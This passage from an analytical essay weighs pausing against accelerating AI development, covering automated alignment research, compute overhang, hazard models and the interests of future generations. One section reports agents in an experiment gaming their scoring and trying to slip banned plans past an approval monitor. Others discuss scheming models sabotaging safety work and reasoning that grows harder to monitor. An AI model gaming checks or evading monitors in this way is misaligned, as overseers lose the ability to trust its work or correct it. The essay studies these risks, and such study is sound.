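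Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancing researchers is no substitute for a halt. Even a large number of enhanced researchers would need many years or decades, and they could not win a race against companies building superintelligence in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares are also very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want humanity to explore other routes too. They do not want the halt to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Soares, Yudkowsky says it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and rejects the choice between "now or never".

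*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce existential risk, because making people less intelligent would not reduce it and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. A supporter of slowing AI has reason to doubt the first premise, since a less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build dangerous AI. The argument is much stronger once a halt is in place, because the extra intelligence can no longer speed up AI development.

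*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues against a more radical plan, repeated embryo selection, which in theory might produce people with IQs of 300 or more. It concludes that ensuring such a successor species has good intentions looks harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose much more modest enhancement and expect the enhanced people to keep ordinary human emotions and motives, although they admit that a small group of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might try to seize power.

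The greater problem is probably time, because people selected as embryos would need some twenty years to grow up before they could start. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of some other catastrophe during a thirty-year halt is about 3%, a small risk to accept if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. But the halt has to last, and antra, an opponent of pausing interviewed in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, doubts that any restriction on training new models would hold for more than three or four years.

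### Grace's answers to the objections

Grace gives examples of people holding back valuable technologies, which many who dismiss the idea of slowing down assume is impossible. Scientists in most countries avoid human cloning, without any explicit agreement between those countries. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. That ban shows that restraint can also be a terrible mistake, since the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

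She responds to the objection that regulators do not understand AI by arguing that they can slow it down perfectly well without understanding it. This is true, but it shows only that AI would slow down. Belrose expects governments to require approval for safety research too, and a rule that delays safety research as much as dangerous work helps much less than one that exempts safety research.

Her most interesting answer concerns rivals. People often call AI development an arms race, in which each side should build whatever the other does. Grace changes the game so that any building at all brings a 50% chance of disaster for everyone. Building costs one unit, disaster costs each side ten, and a side that builds alone and survives takes ten from the other. The expected results for one side are then:

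| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by doing what the other does, so two sides that can reassure each other have no reason to race. With Grace's payoffs, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each side should build whatever the other does, and the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is far below that. But these payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower limit drops to about 8%, within the range of the surveyed estimates.

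Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one case, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of one's own safety work benefits the rival. Putting all of one's effort into safety then guarantees losing the race, but it is still the best choice in the model because it brings the winning rival halfway to full safety. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace says her models are probably not very good, and concludes only that it is far from obvious whether one should go faster or slower. She also thinks the arguments that speed is safer could end up favoring either speed or delay.

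### When early time is worth most

An extra year before the threshold is most valuable if models become capable of takeover before they reach it. It is also valuable if current models already have the faults that will matter in their successors, and if researchers have a backlog of experiments ready to run. If the remaining work is building a secure data centre or negotiating a treaty, starting early helps even if researchers have little left to learn from current models.

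An extra year before the threshold is worth least when the important faults appear only in stronger models, or when capable and trustworthy AI assistants will soon be available. If such assistants made research ten times as fast, they would do that year's work in about five weeks. But if they only supplied more labour, and each round of experiments still took nine months, they would help no more than the thousand researchers in the first table.

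## Whether AI systems can do the alignment work

AI assistants that made alignment research ten times as fast would be a reason to reach the threshold early, if people could trust their work. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed making such an assistant the field's first goal. People would only have to align one AI system well enough that it could help them align a more capable one, which would then help with the next, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike called the first such system a minimal viable product for alignment. He thought people could supervise it because judging a solution is often easier than finding one.

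OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time. The team had four years to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power. According to Fortune, the team never received its promised share of computing power. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike took up similar work at Anthropic. OpenAI now wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and writes that such a system could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher.

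An assistant like this could be valuable whenever it arrived. The argument for a rapid push, which would bring it sooner on purpose, needs five claims to hold:

1. AI systems become useful for alignment before they reach takeover capability.
2. People can check the work these systems do.
3. AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research.
4. Developers actually spend the AI labour on safety.
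5. Reaching the threshold sooner gains more than it forfeits.

### Useful before dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the plan in detail in two essays from 2025. In *AI for AI safety*, he describes a "sweet spot" that corresponds to the interval between the threshold and takeover capability. He doubts that it will last. Carlsmith would also use AI labour for other safety work, but he considers automated alignment research the most important use.

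His account places all AI systems on a single scale of capability. A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety* accepts this for a toy model but points out that a system's safety depends on much besides its capability. Real systems are also better at some things than at others, and the dangerous skills may come first. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. A month later, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents had completed successfully. Those tasks dated from before August, so newer agents may need less help. Still, the ability to break into computers, which would be a large part of takeover capability, seems to be arriving before the ability to do research unsupervised.

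Whether AI systems can help with alignment before they become dangerous also depends on what kind of help is needed. A system can run experiments and write code without being much of a threat. A system that could work out how a superintelligence might deceive its developers would have to understand deception and the weaknesses of human oversight, and it would probably need access to the developer's training code. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any system able to solve the central problem would already be dangerous. Even if they are right, less dangerous systems might still be able to do most of the surrounding research.

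### What automated researchers have done

The best evidence on that surrounding research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which was done partly at Anthropic. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request so that a model obeys it).

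Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

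The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took them an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

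This comparison favors the agents because each human idea got a single attempt, with no chance to adjust it after seeing the result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct contest. But being able to try 150 ideas cheaply is much of what a developer would want from automated researchers.

In a separate trial, closer to Leike's plan, a weaker model helped to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The data consisted of only about 2,400 examples. After training on it, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit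 covered only the failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

Agents do much worse when a research question has no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

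The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors', but the agents tested them on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for something weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same research design. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

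Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Twelve collaborators had tried to predict the results, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People who study these systems professionally can therefore underestimate them, and developers have released stronger models since. In the summer of 2026, though, agents could do alignment research when somebody had already defined success but did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

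### Checking the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He would automate that research first, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to automate the rest safely.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan to have AI systems do alignment work could fail even if none of them tries to undermine it. At each stage, somebody has to look at all the evidence and estimate the chance that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, because a realistic test would give a possibly treacherous system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to infer it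 from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People often misjudge what such results imply, and an AI system that learns from their judgements will learn their errors.

People make these mistakes without AI too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

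Many copies of the same agent will also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, an honest model always passes a test, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let a scheming model pass every time. Even if every result is reported truthfully, a model that passes all ten then has about a 9% chance of scheming.

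Developers could train agents to make such judgements well in two main ways. They could train them on similar questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could divide a difficult judgement into smaller, easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it while a person decides the point on which the dispute depends. Bowkis and colleagues consider neither approach ready. The smaller judgements may still be hard to make, and existing methods do not combine the answers properly when their errors are related.

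AI systems could also review each other's research. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But the reviewers may just have been harsh. Both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The quantity of work is also a difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If people must do a fifth of the work, AI that does the rest instantly makes the whole only five times as fast. Developers can escape this limit by checking less, which is what Bowkis and colleagues fear they will do.

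Automated monitoring handles part of the oversight. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Such monitoring can stop a forbidden action, but it is much less likely to detect that an agent has misread an experiment, because that breaks no rule.

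### Sabotage and hidden reasoning

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but a misaligned assistant might also make them deliberately. It could leave a gap in a monitoring program, describe a weak test as a strong one or withhold its best ideas, while doing excellent work on making AI more capable. Carlsmith treats such selective sabotage as one of the main objections to the plan. It is especially serious at the start because each model helps to assess the next. If the first one is scheming, every later assessment may rest on work it tampered with.

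Developers can get useful work from an AI assistant without trusting it completely. They can give it work that others can test, and deny it access to the systems that monitor it. They can also test their monitors against AI systems instructed to misbehave, which is the approach of a field called *AI control*. These precautions work best on the well-defined research that agents already do well.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in their own experiment and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to get a banned plan past the monitor that had to approve it. One of these agents wrote that it could defend the plan "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its task, and none are among the results the researchers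 reported. But the count includes only the cheating they detected, and they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Current models reason in words and often write down what they are doing, which Bowkis and colleagues give as one reason why misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch. In a post describing extra restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that nobody can assume alignment and safety will keep pace. A stronger model may need fewer written steps to do the same task, or it may learn to leave out reasoning that is penalized.

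If models' reasoning becomes harder to follow as they become more capable, the sweet spot could disappear before any model is capable of takeover. Developers would still have capable assistants that could not overpower anyone, but would have lost one of the best ways to tell whether those assistants were helping. The most useful models for alignment research might then be somewhat weaker than the most capable ones available.

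### Whether safety research speeds up as much

If AI assistants speed up capability research as much as alignment research, developers will build AI capable of takeover sooner and will have done the same amount of alignment research by then as they would have without the assistants.

Suppose that, without AI help, it would take four years of capability research to get from the threshold to AI capable of takeover, and six years of research to solve alignment.

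| What AI does | Years until takeover capability | Alignment research done, in unaided years |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no help | 4 | 4 |
| Speeds up both kinds of research fourfold | 1 | 4 |
| Speeds up capability fourfold, alignment twofold | 1 | 2 |
| Speeds up capability twofold, alignment fourfold | 2 | 8 |
| Speeds up both fourfold, with capability research paused for a year | 2 | 8 |

Only the last two cases reach the required six years. Speeding everything up fourfold leaves alignment researchers where they would have been without AI, but gives legislators and treaty negotiators one year to act instead of four. With equal acceleration, which is all the third claim on the list requires, the plan therefore neither harms nor helps alignment research.

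*Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* gives a reason to expect AI to speed up alignment and capabilities research about equally. Many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning work, such as fixing code and collecting good training data, and AI should help with these whatever their purpose. Alignment research might even speed up more, because its experiments can be small. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues needed one chip for half an hour per attempt, while a developer may have to train a large model to find out whether a capability improvement works.

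A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes the opposite view, arguing that progress in capability eventually shows up in measurable results such as revenue, while people can assess alignment only with their own faulty judgement. The reader adds that capability researchers can recover from nearly any failure and try again, and concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however much work goes into automating alignment. Chen and colleagues have a related worry about their own method, which is that some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, and each attempt to fix those would take far longer than half an hour.

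Companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research in general, but apparently none that would settle this dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the automated "research intern" it had promised a year earlier. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI took these measurements itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

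Anthropic also rated its own research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy and found that by August Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to assess AI's work carries its own risk.

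None of these numbers measures how much faster the research goes. An agent's working day can be worth much less than a person's, and speeding up one task may only leave researchers waiting for chips. In the system card (safety report) for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, also from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Staff opinions are not a reliable substitute for measurement. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the non-profit METR, examines an earlier Anthropic report and cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also thinks Anthropic's report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

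The economists and AI researchers behind Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no additional people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. On the other side, the easiest improvements run out first. In their baseline model, the acceleration sustains itself if

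> s + r × c > 1

If algorithms improve by 1%, AI becomes c% more capable, and the rate of further improvements changes by s% before counting AI's help. If AI becomes 1% more capable, that rate rises by r%. In older industries s is well below 1, so AI's help, c × r, has to make up the difference. With made-up values of 0.4 for s and 0.5 for c, r would have to be above 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They think the gain has been rising lately, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

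A weak loop lengthens the time after the threshold, which helps anyone who hopes to use that time. But it also means that AI still adds only moderately to research. Judging the plan would require an estimate like the 9% figure, but measured for alignment research, and no such estimate seems to exist.

### Who gets the labour

Developers influence the balance between the two kinds of research when they decide what their agents work on. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety. Safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research was about 12%. Anthropic, which again supplied the figures, calls them conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, so the share of computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

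If safety work gets roughly 12% of the agents' labour, a developer could raise that share to 50% without any new discovery. Safety would then get about four times as much labour and capability work would get over two-fifths less, so the ratio of safety to capability labour would rise about sevenfold. The gain in useful results would be smaller, since the best projects presumably come first, and some alignment work also makes models more capable. Even so, few technical advances are likely to favour alignment that strongly.

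Companies may not carry out this plan. They present redirecting AI labour to safety as their strategy, but none has committed a particular share of that labour, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, in its summary of an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI did name a share for its superalignment team, but that precedent is discouraging. Companies would also have to redirect the labour just when it had become most valuable for building the next model.

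### What arriving sooner adds

If AI systems at the threshold do a great deal of sound alignment research, each month spent there is valuable. That alone is not a reason to reach the threshold sooner, because a developer who arrives a year early and continues at the same speed spends no more time there.

Let h be the amount of alignment research that people do in a month without such assistants, and a the amount done in a month with them. A push increases the total only if

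> a × (extra months at the threshold) > h × (months saved on the way there)

If AI assistants make alignment research ten times as fast, a push that reaches the threshold twelve months sooner has to add only 1.2 months there to make up for the lost research time. But a push by itself adds no time at the threshold. It may even shorten that time, because the money, staff and chips behind the push remain available after developers reach the threshold. If the same push cut the time at the threshold by one month, the total loss would equal 22 months of human research, twelve from arriving early and ten from the lost month.

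Something therefore has to hold development back at the threshold. But a developer or government that could do this after a push could normally also do it after arriving at the ordinary pace, and would then have the additional year of human research. Pushing is the better choice only if arriving early makes the later delay possible or longer. This might happen because the push gives a careful developer a lead over its rivals, or because some outside event sets the date of takeover capability regardless of what the developer does. Experiments on automated alignment research provide no evidence about either possibility. Neither does Bostrom's expectation that safety research will advance fastest once the real system exists, which supports pausing at that point more than hurrying to reach it.

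Pushing ahead is also hard to undo. If the AI assistants turn out to be untrustworthy, or good only at problems that somebody has already found a way to score, the developers will have given up a year of human research and built a more dangerous model.

People who work on automated research do not necessarily want to hurry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company was publishing its figures. OpenAI says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, despite the possible benefits for alignment.

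Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, rejected deliberate acceleration in a 2023 post called *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that if unaligned AGI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, speeding up progress towards AGI is bad by default, and anyone who wants to do so for the sake of safety needs much stronger evidence than a plausible story. It did not accept that others would soon make the same advances anyway, or that developers should draw out the abilities of existing systems early to avoid surprises later. Conjecture wrote the post before agents could do any of the research described above. The agents' results since then make it more plausible that time at the threshold would be useful, but they do not weaken Conjecture's objection to hurrying.

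## Compute that accumulates during a slowdown

Another argument for hurrying rests on the sudden jump that Belrose expects at the end of a pause. The supposed cause is *compute overhang*, the computing power that accumulates while development is held back.

Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model larger than today's largest. Chip factories keep running, companies keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each chip. When the governments lift the ban, developers can immediately train a far larger model, skipping the intermediate ones that would otherwise have come out one at a time.

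The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to a study that Gan cites. If the stock of AI chips grew that fast through a two-year ban, developers would have sixteen times as much computing power when it ended. Research would speed up by less than that, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, which would make research four times as fast.

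Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for earlier cases of overhang and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because a close parallel would need a technology that kept scaling up one main input until an outside event temporarily stopped it. The research group AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, doubts that history contains such a case.

### Altman's argument and its record

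In February 2023, Altman used this idea to defend OpenAI's speed. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. He argued that if AGI came early, there would be "less of a compute overhang", so the takeoff would probably be slower and researchers would have more time to learn by experiment how to make AGI safe.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same case at greater length. It argues that people should be willing to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it, because time during takeoff is worth more. It also lists events that could suddenly increase the supply of computing power later, including better chips, a rush of capital and a moratorium on large training runs.

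Investment in AI computing surged, and Sam Altman helped drive it. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out the contradiction between his plans for chips and OpenAI's safety aims, and its author later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% higher than the previous year's.

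Altman's argument depended on computing power being scarce when AGI arrived, so new chips weaken it even if, as a defender could say, chips in constant use are not an overhang. Every new data centre lets a developer run more copies of the first AGI system, and those copies can do more research on its successor. AGI would still arrive with fewer chips in 2027 than in 2030, but hurrying can no longer produce the scenario Altman described in 2023, in which AGI arrives while computing power is scarce.

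In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hurrying would not have prevented a sudden jump. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power to run might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand much faster AIs. They see plenty of room for such improvement because a data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

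Training also takes far more hardware than running the finished model. A commenter on the AI Impacts post estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If so, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies as soon as the training ended. Some overhang therefore exists at any pace of development, but a pause that let more chips accumulate would allow more copies.

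The site's main objection is that producing smarter AIs as early as possible doesn't teach anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea "practically a non sequitur". That seems too harsh, because Altman did explain the connection by arguing that a slow takeoff leaves more time to study capable systems. They also call his argument an excuse and say his later rush for chips showed it was hollow. His conduct may show how much weight he gave the argument, but not whether the argument is right.

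### Which restrictions leave an overhang

According to AI Impacts, a restriction causes rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Developers must also be able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

A limit that applies only to training meets these conditions most easily. Companies can still sell access to their existing models, so they have a reason to keep buying chips. The limit might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or the government might repeal it, alarmed by a foreign breakthrough.

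Developers may not fully catch up after a slowdown. A developer learns from each training run how to do a larger one, and would do a huge run better after one a tenth of the size. Progress also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, so a company whose models have stopped improving may have less of each. AI Impacts thinks developers would partly catch up, but does not claim to know how much.

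The size of the overhang depends partly on how a pause is designed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests, as a stopgap, that the government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This would be relatively simple to enforce and would protect the companies' income, but that income would also pay for more chips. Companies might also stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would go on making models cheaper to run. A pause that companies can easily tolerate may therefore leave a larger overhang than one that hurts them.

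The AI Futures Project worries more about international agreements, because these could last for years or decades. It describes the computing power left unused under an agreement as "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so its *AI 2040* plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent named after nuclear mutually assured destruction. There is also less time to respond to cheating as chips accumulate. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a rival six months behind a halted leader would need a year to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later.

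If governments limit chips as well as training, no stock of unused hardware will be available when the limits end, but better algorithms may still accumulate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on computing power are unlikely, by themselves, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. To do that, a cap might have to be a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

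A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* thinks a shortage of chips might speed up the search for efficient methods, some of which would work just as well at a larger scale once chips became plentiful again. AI Impacts is sceptical that researchers can switch easily from scaling up to improving algorithms, and notes that some improvements help only in large models. If algorithms do keep improving, a limit on chips shrinks the later jump but doesn't prevent it.

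When lower investment causes the slowdown, the chips that would have accumulated are never made. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slower rise in spending would delay progress, using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030. In its illustrative scenario, AI that completes month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that finding new algorithms takes computing power for experiments, so a chip shortage also slows progress on algorithms. It also assumes that AI does not start to improve itself through software alone.

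A slowdown caused by reduced investment leaves little or no compute overhang. Investors can change their minds quickly, but the chips and data centres they would then fund still have to be built. The same is true of a slowdown caused by taxes or other measures that make computing power more expensive.

### Crossing the dangerous levels faster

In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause slightly raised the chance of catastrophe when safety research achieved nothing. That comparison left out the chips that accumulate during the pause, and including them means the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe.

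Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a developer who pauses at the start of takeoff comes back with four times as much of it and does research twice as fast. The advantage shrinks at higher levels of capability, because a developer who never paused would have reached those levels later, with more chips. If t is the month in which the developer would have reached some level without the pause, then

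> time spent at that level = usual time × 2^(t/12) / (2^(t/12) + 1)

When development resumes after the twelve-month pause, the first level takes half its usual time and the last takes about 74%. The takeoff lasts a little over 11 months instead of 18, so it ends 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The extra chips therefore offset almost seven of the twelve months.

During the pause, people still use the initial model, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards the developer spends less time with each of the stronger models, which removes 0.201 of state risk (the danger from having a model in use). The pause therefore lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to 1.213 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 70%, even though nobody has learned anything.

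A later pause does less good and eventually does harm, as Gan's formula shows.

| Pause begins in month | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

Starting the pause later changes the saving little, but it makes the model in use during the pause far more dangerous. By month 12.8, that model's monthly hazard is more than nine times the initial model's, and the risk from using it during the pause cancels out the saving. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, the break-even starting date is month 30.

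In this calculation, an overhang saves lives by rushing humanity through the most dangerous levels of capability, which is the usual reason people fear one. If safety research is useless, an extra month at those levels only gives the models another month in which to cause a catastrophe. The pause moves time from the end of the takeoff, which is very dangerous, to the beginning, which is nearly harmless.

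The result depends on Gan's assumption that step risk, the danger of training a stronger model, adds up to the same total at any speed. Under this assumption, crossing a level twice as fast doubles the step risk per month but halves the number of months.

Suppose instead that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger from training, while the risk of a takeoff without a pause stays at 75% and the rest of Gan's scenario is unchanged. A year's pause at the start now raises the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. The pause stops being useful once doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly danger. Nobody has measured this relationship, so we can't tell from this calculation whether an overhang is harmful. But it does show that a pause can be worthwhile even if progress is faster afterward.

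Gan's result also depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause, since the model treats that growth as unaffected by policy. If investors lost interest during the pause, the feared jump would be smaller, but the developer would also pass through the dangerous levels more slowly.

A developer can use the accumulated chips for safety research instead of capability research. After a year's pause, it needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the original schedule one year late, down from half before the pause. Suppose it does only safety research during the pause, and afterward gives safety all the computing power that the schedule does not require. If that research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%. A major drawback is that customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30. But the example shows that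 accumulated computing power can be an advantage if somebody limits how fast capabilities advance after the pause.

### Whether institutions lose time

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argues for steady progress on the grounds that a gradual transition lets people and governments experience each generation of AI, adjust the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. Bostrom likewise warns that after a pause the world may have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts so long that ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models and nobody can govern them.

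In Gan's example, institutions get about five more months in total, but almost seven fewer between the first and last stages of takeoff. On balance, this helps with work that does not depend on seeing the next model, such as securing data centres or training inspectors. But it hurts a legislature that acts only after something has gone wrong, because the next problem may arrive before it has dealt with the first.

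People can keep using existing models during a pause on training. AI Impacts points out that society probably needs widespread use to adapt. Schools, courts and employers could spend the pause catching up with existing systems, though they would learn much less about stronger future ones. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* cautions against assuming that the rebound after a pause outweighs the delay, since the delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is only a side effect.

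Resuming development in small steps, as Karnofsky proposed, would avoid much of the rebound. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising limit, or audits that test each large model for safety. Institutions would then see each level before the next arrived. A government would still have to keep to the schedule while companies with full data centres pressed it to go faster.

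## Whose interests count in the cost of waiting

A slowdown also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. A ten-year delay could deprive someone dying of cancer of a cure, but it hardly matters to people who might live a thousand years from now, as long as humanity survives. Two people who agree on every estimate of risk can therefore disagree by decades about the best time to launch, depending on whose interests they count.

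### Future generations

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper argues that delaying humanity's spread into space loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Each year of delay still loses a vast number of possible lives, because stars are burning up energy that could support them. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of even one billion years is ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

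In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom quotes a similar claim Bostrom made in 2013, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The arithmetic works if the future could hold at least 10^16 lives, because a millionth of a percentage point of that is a hundred million.

The ten-million-year figure measures how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, and isn't a proposal to wait that long. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly destroy itself in some other way before then. On this view, someone who gives future generations full weight should choose the launch date with the lowest total risk, as in Binder's model.

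Many altruists want to help people who exist, or who will exist in any case, but see no comparable duty to bring additional happy people into the world. So for them, deaths during a delay matter much more.

### People now alive

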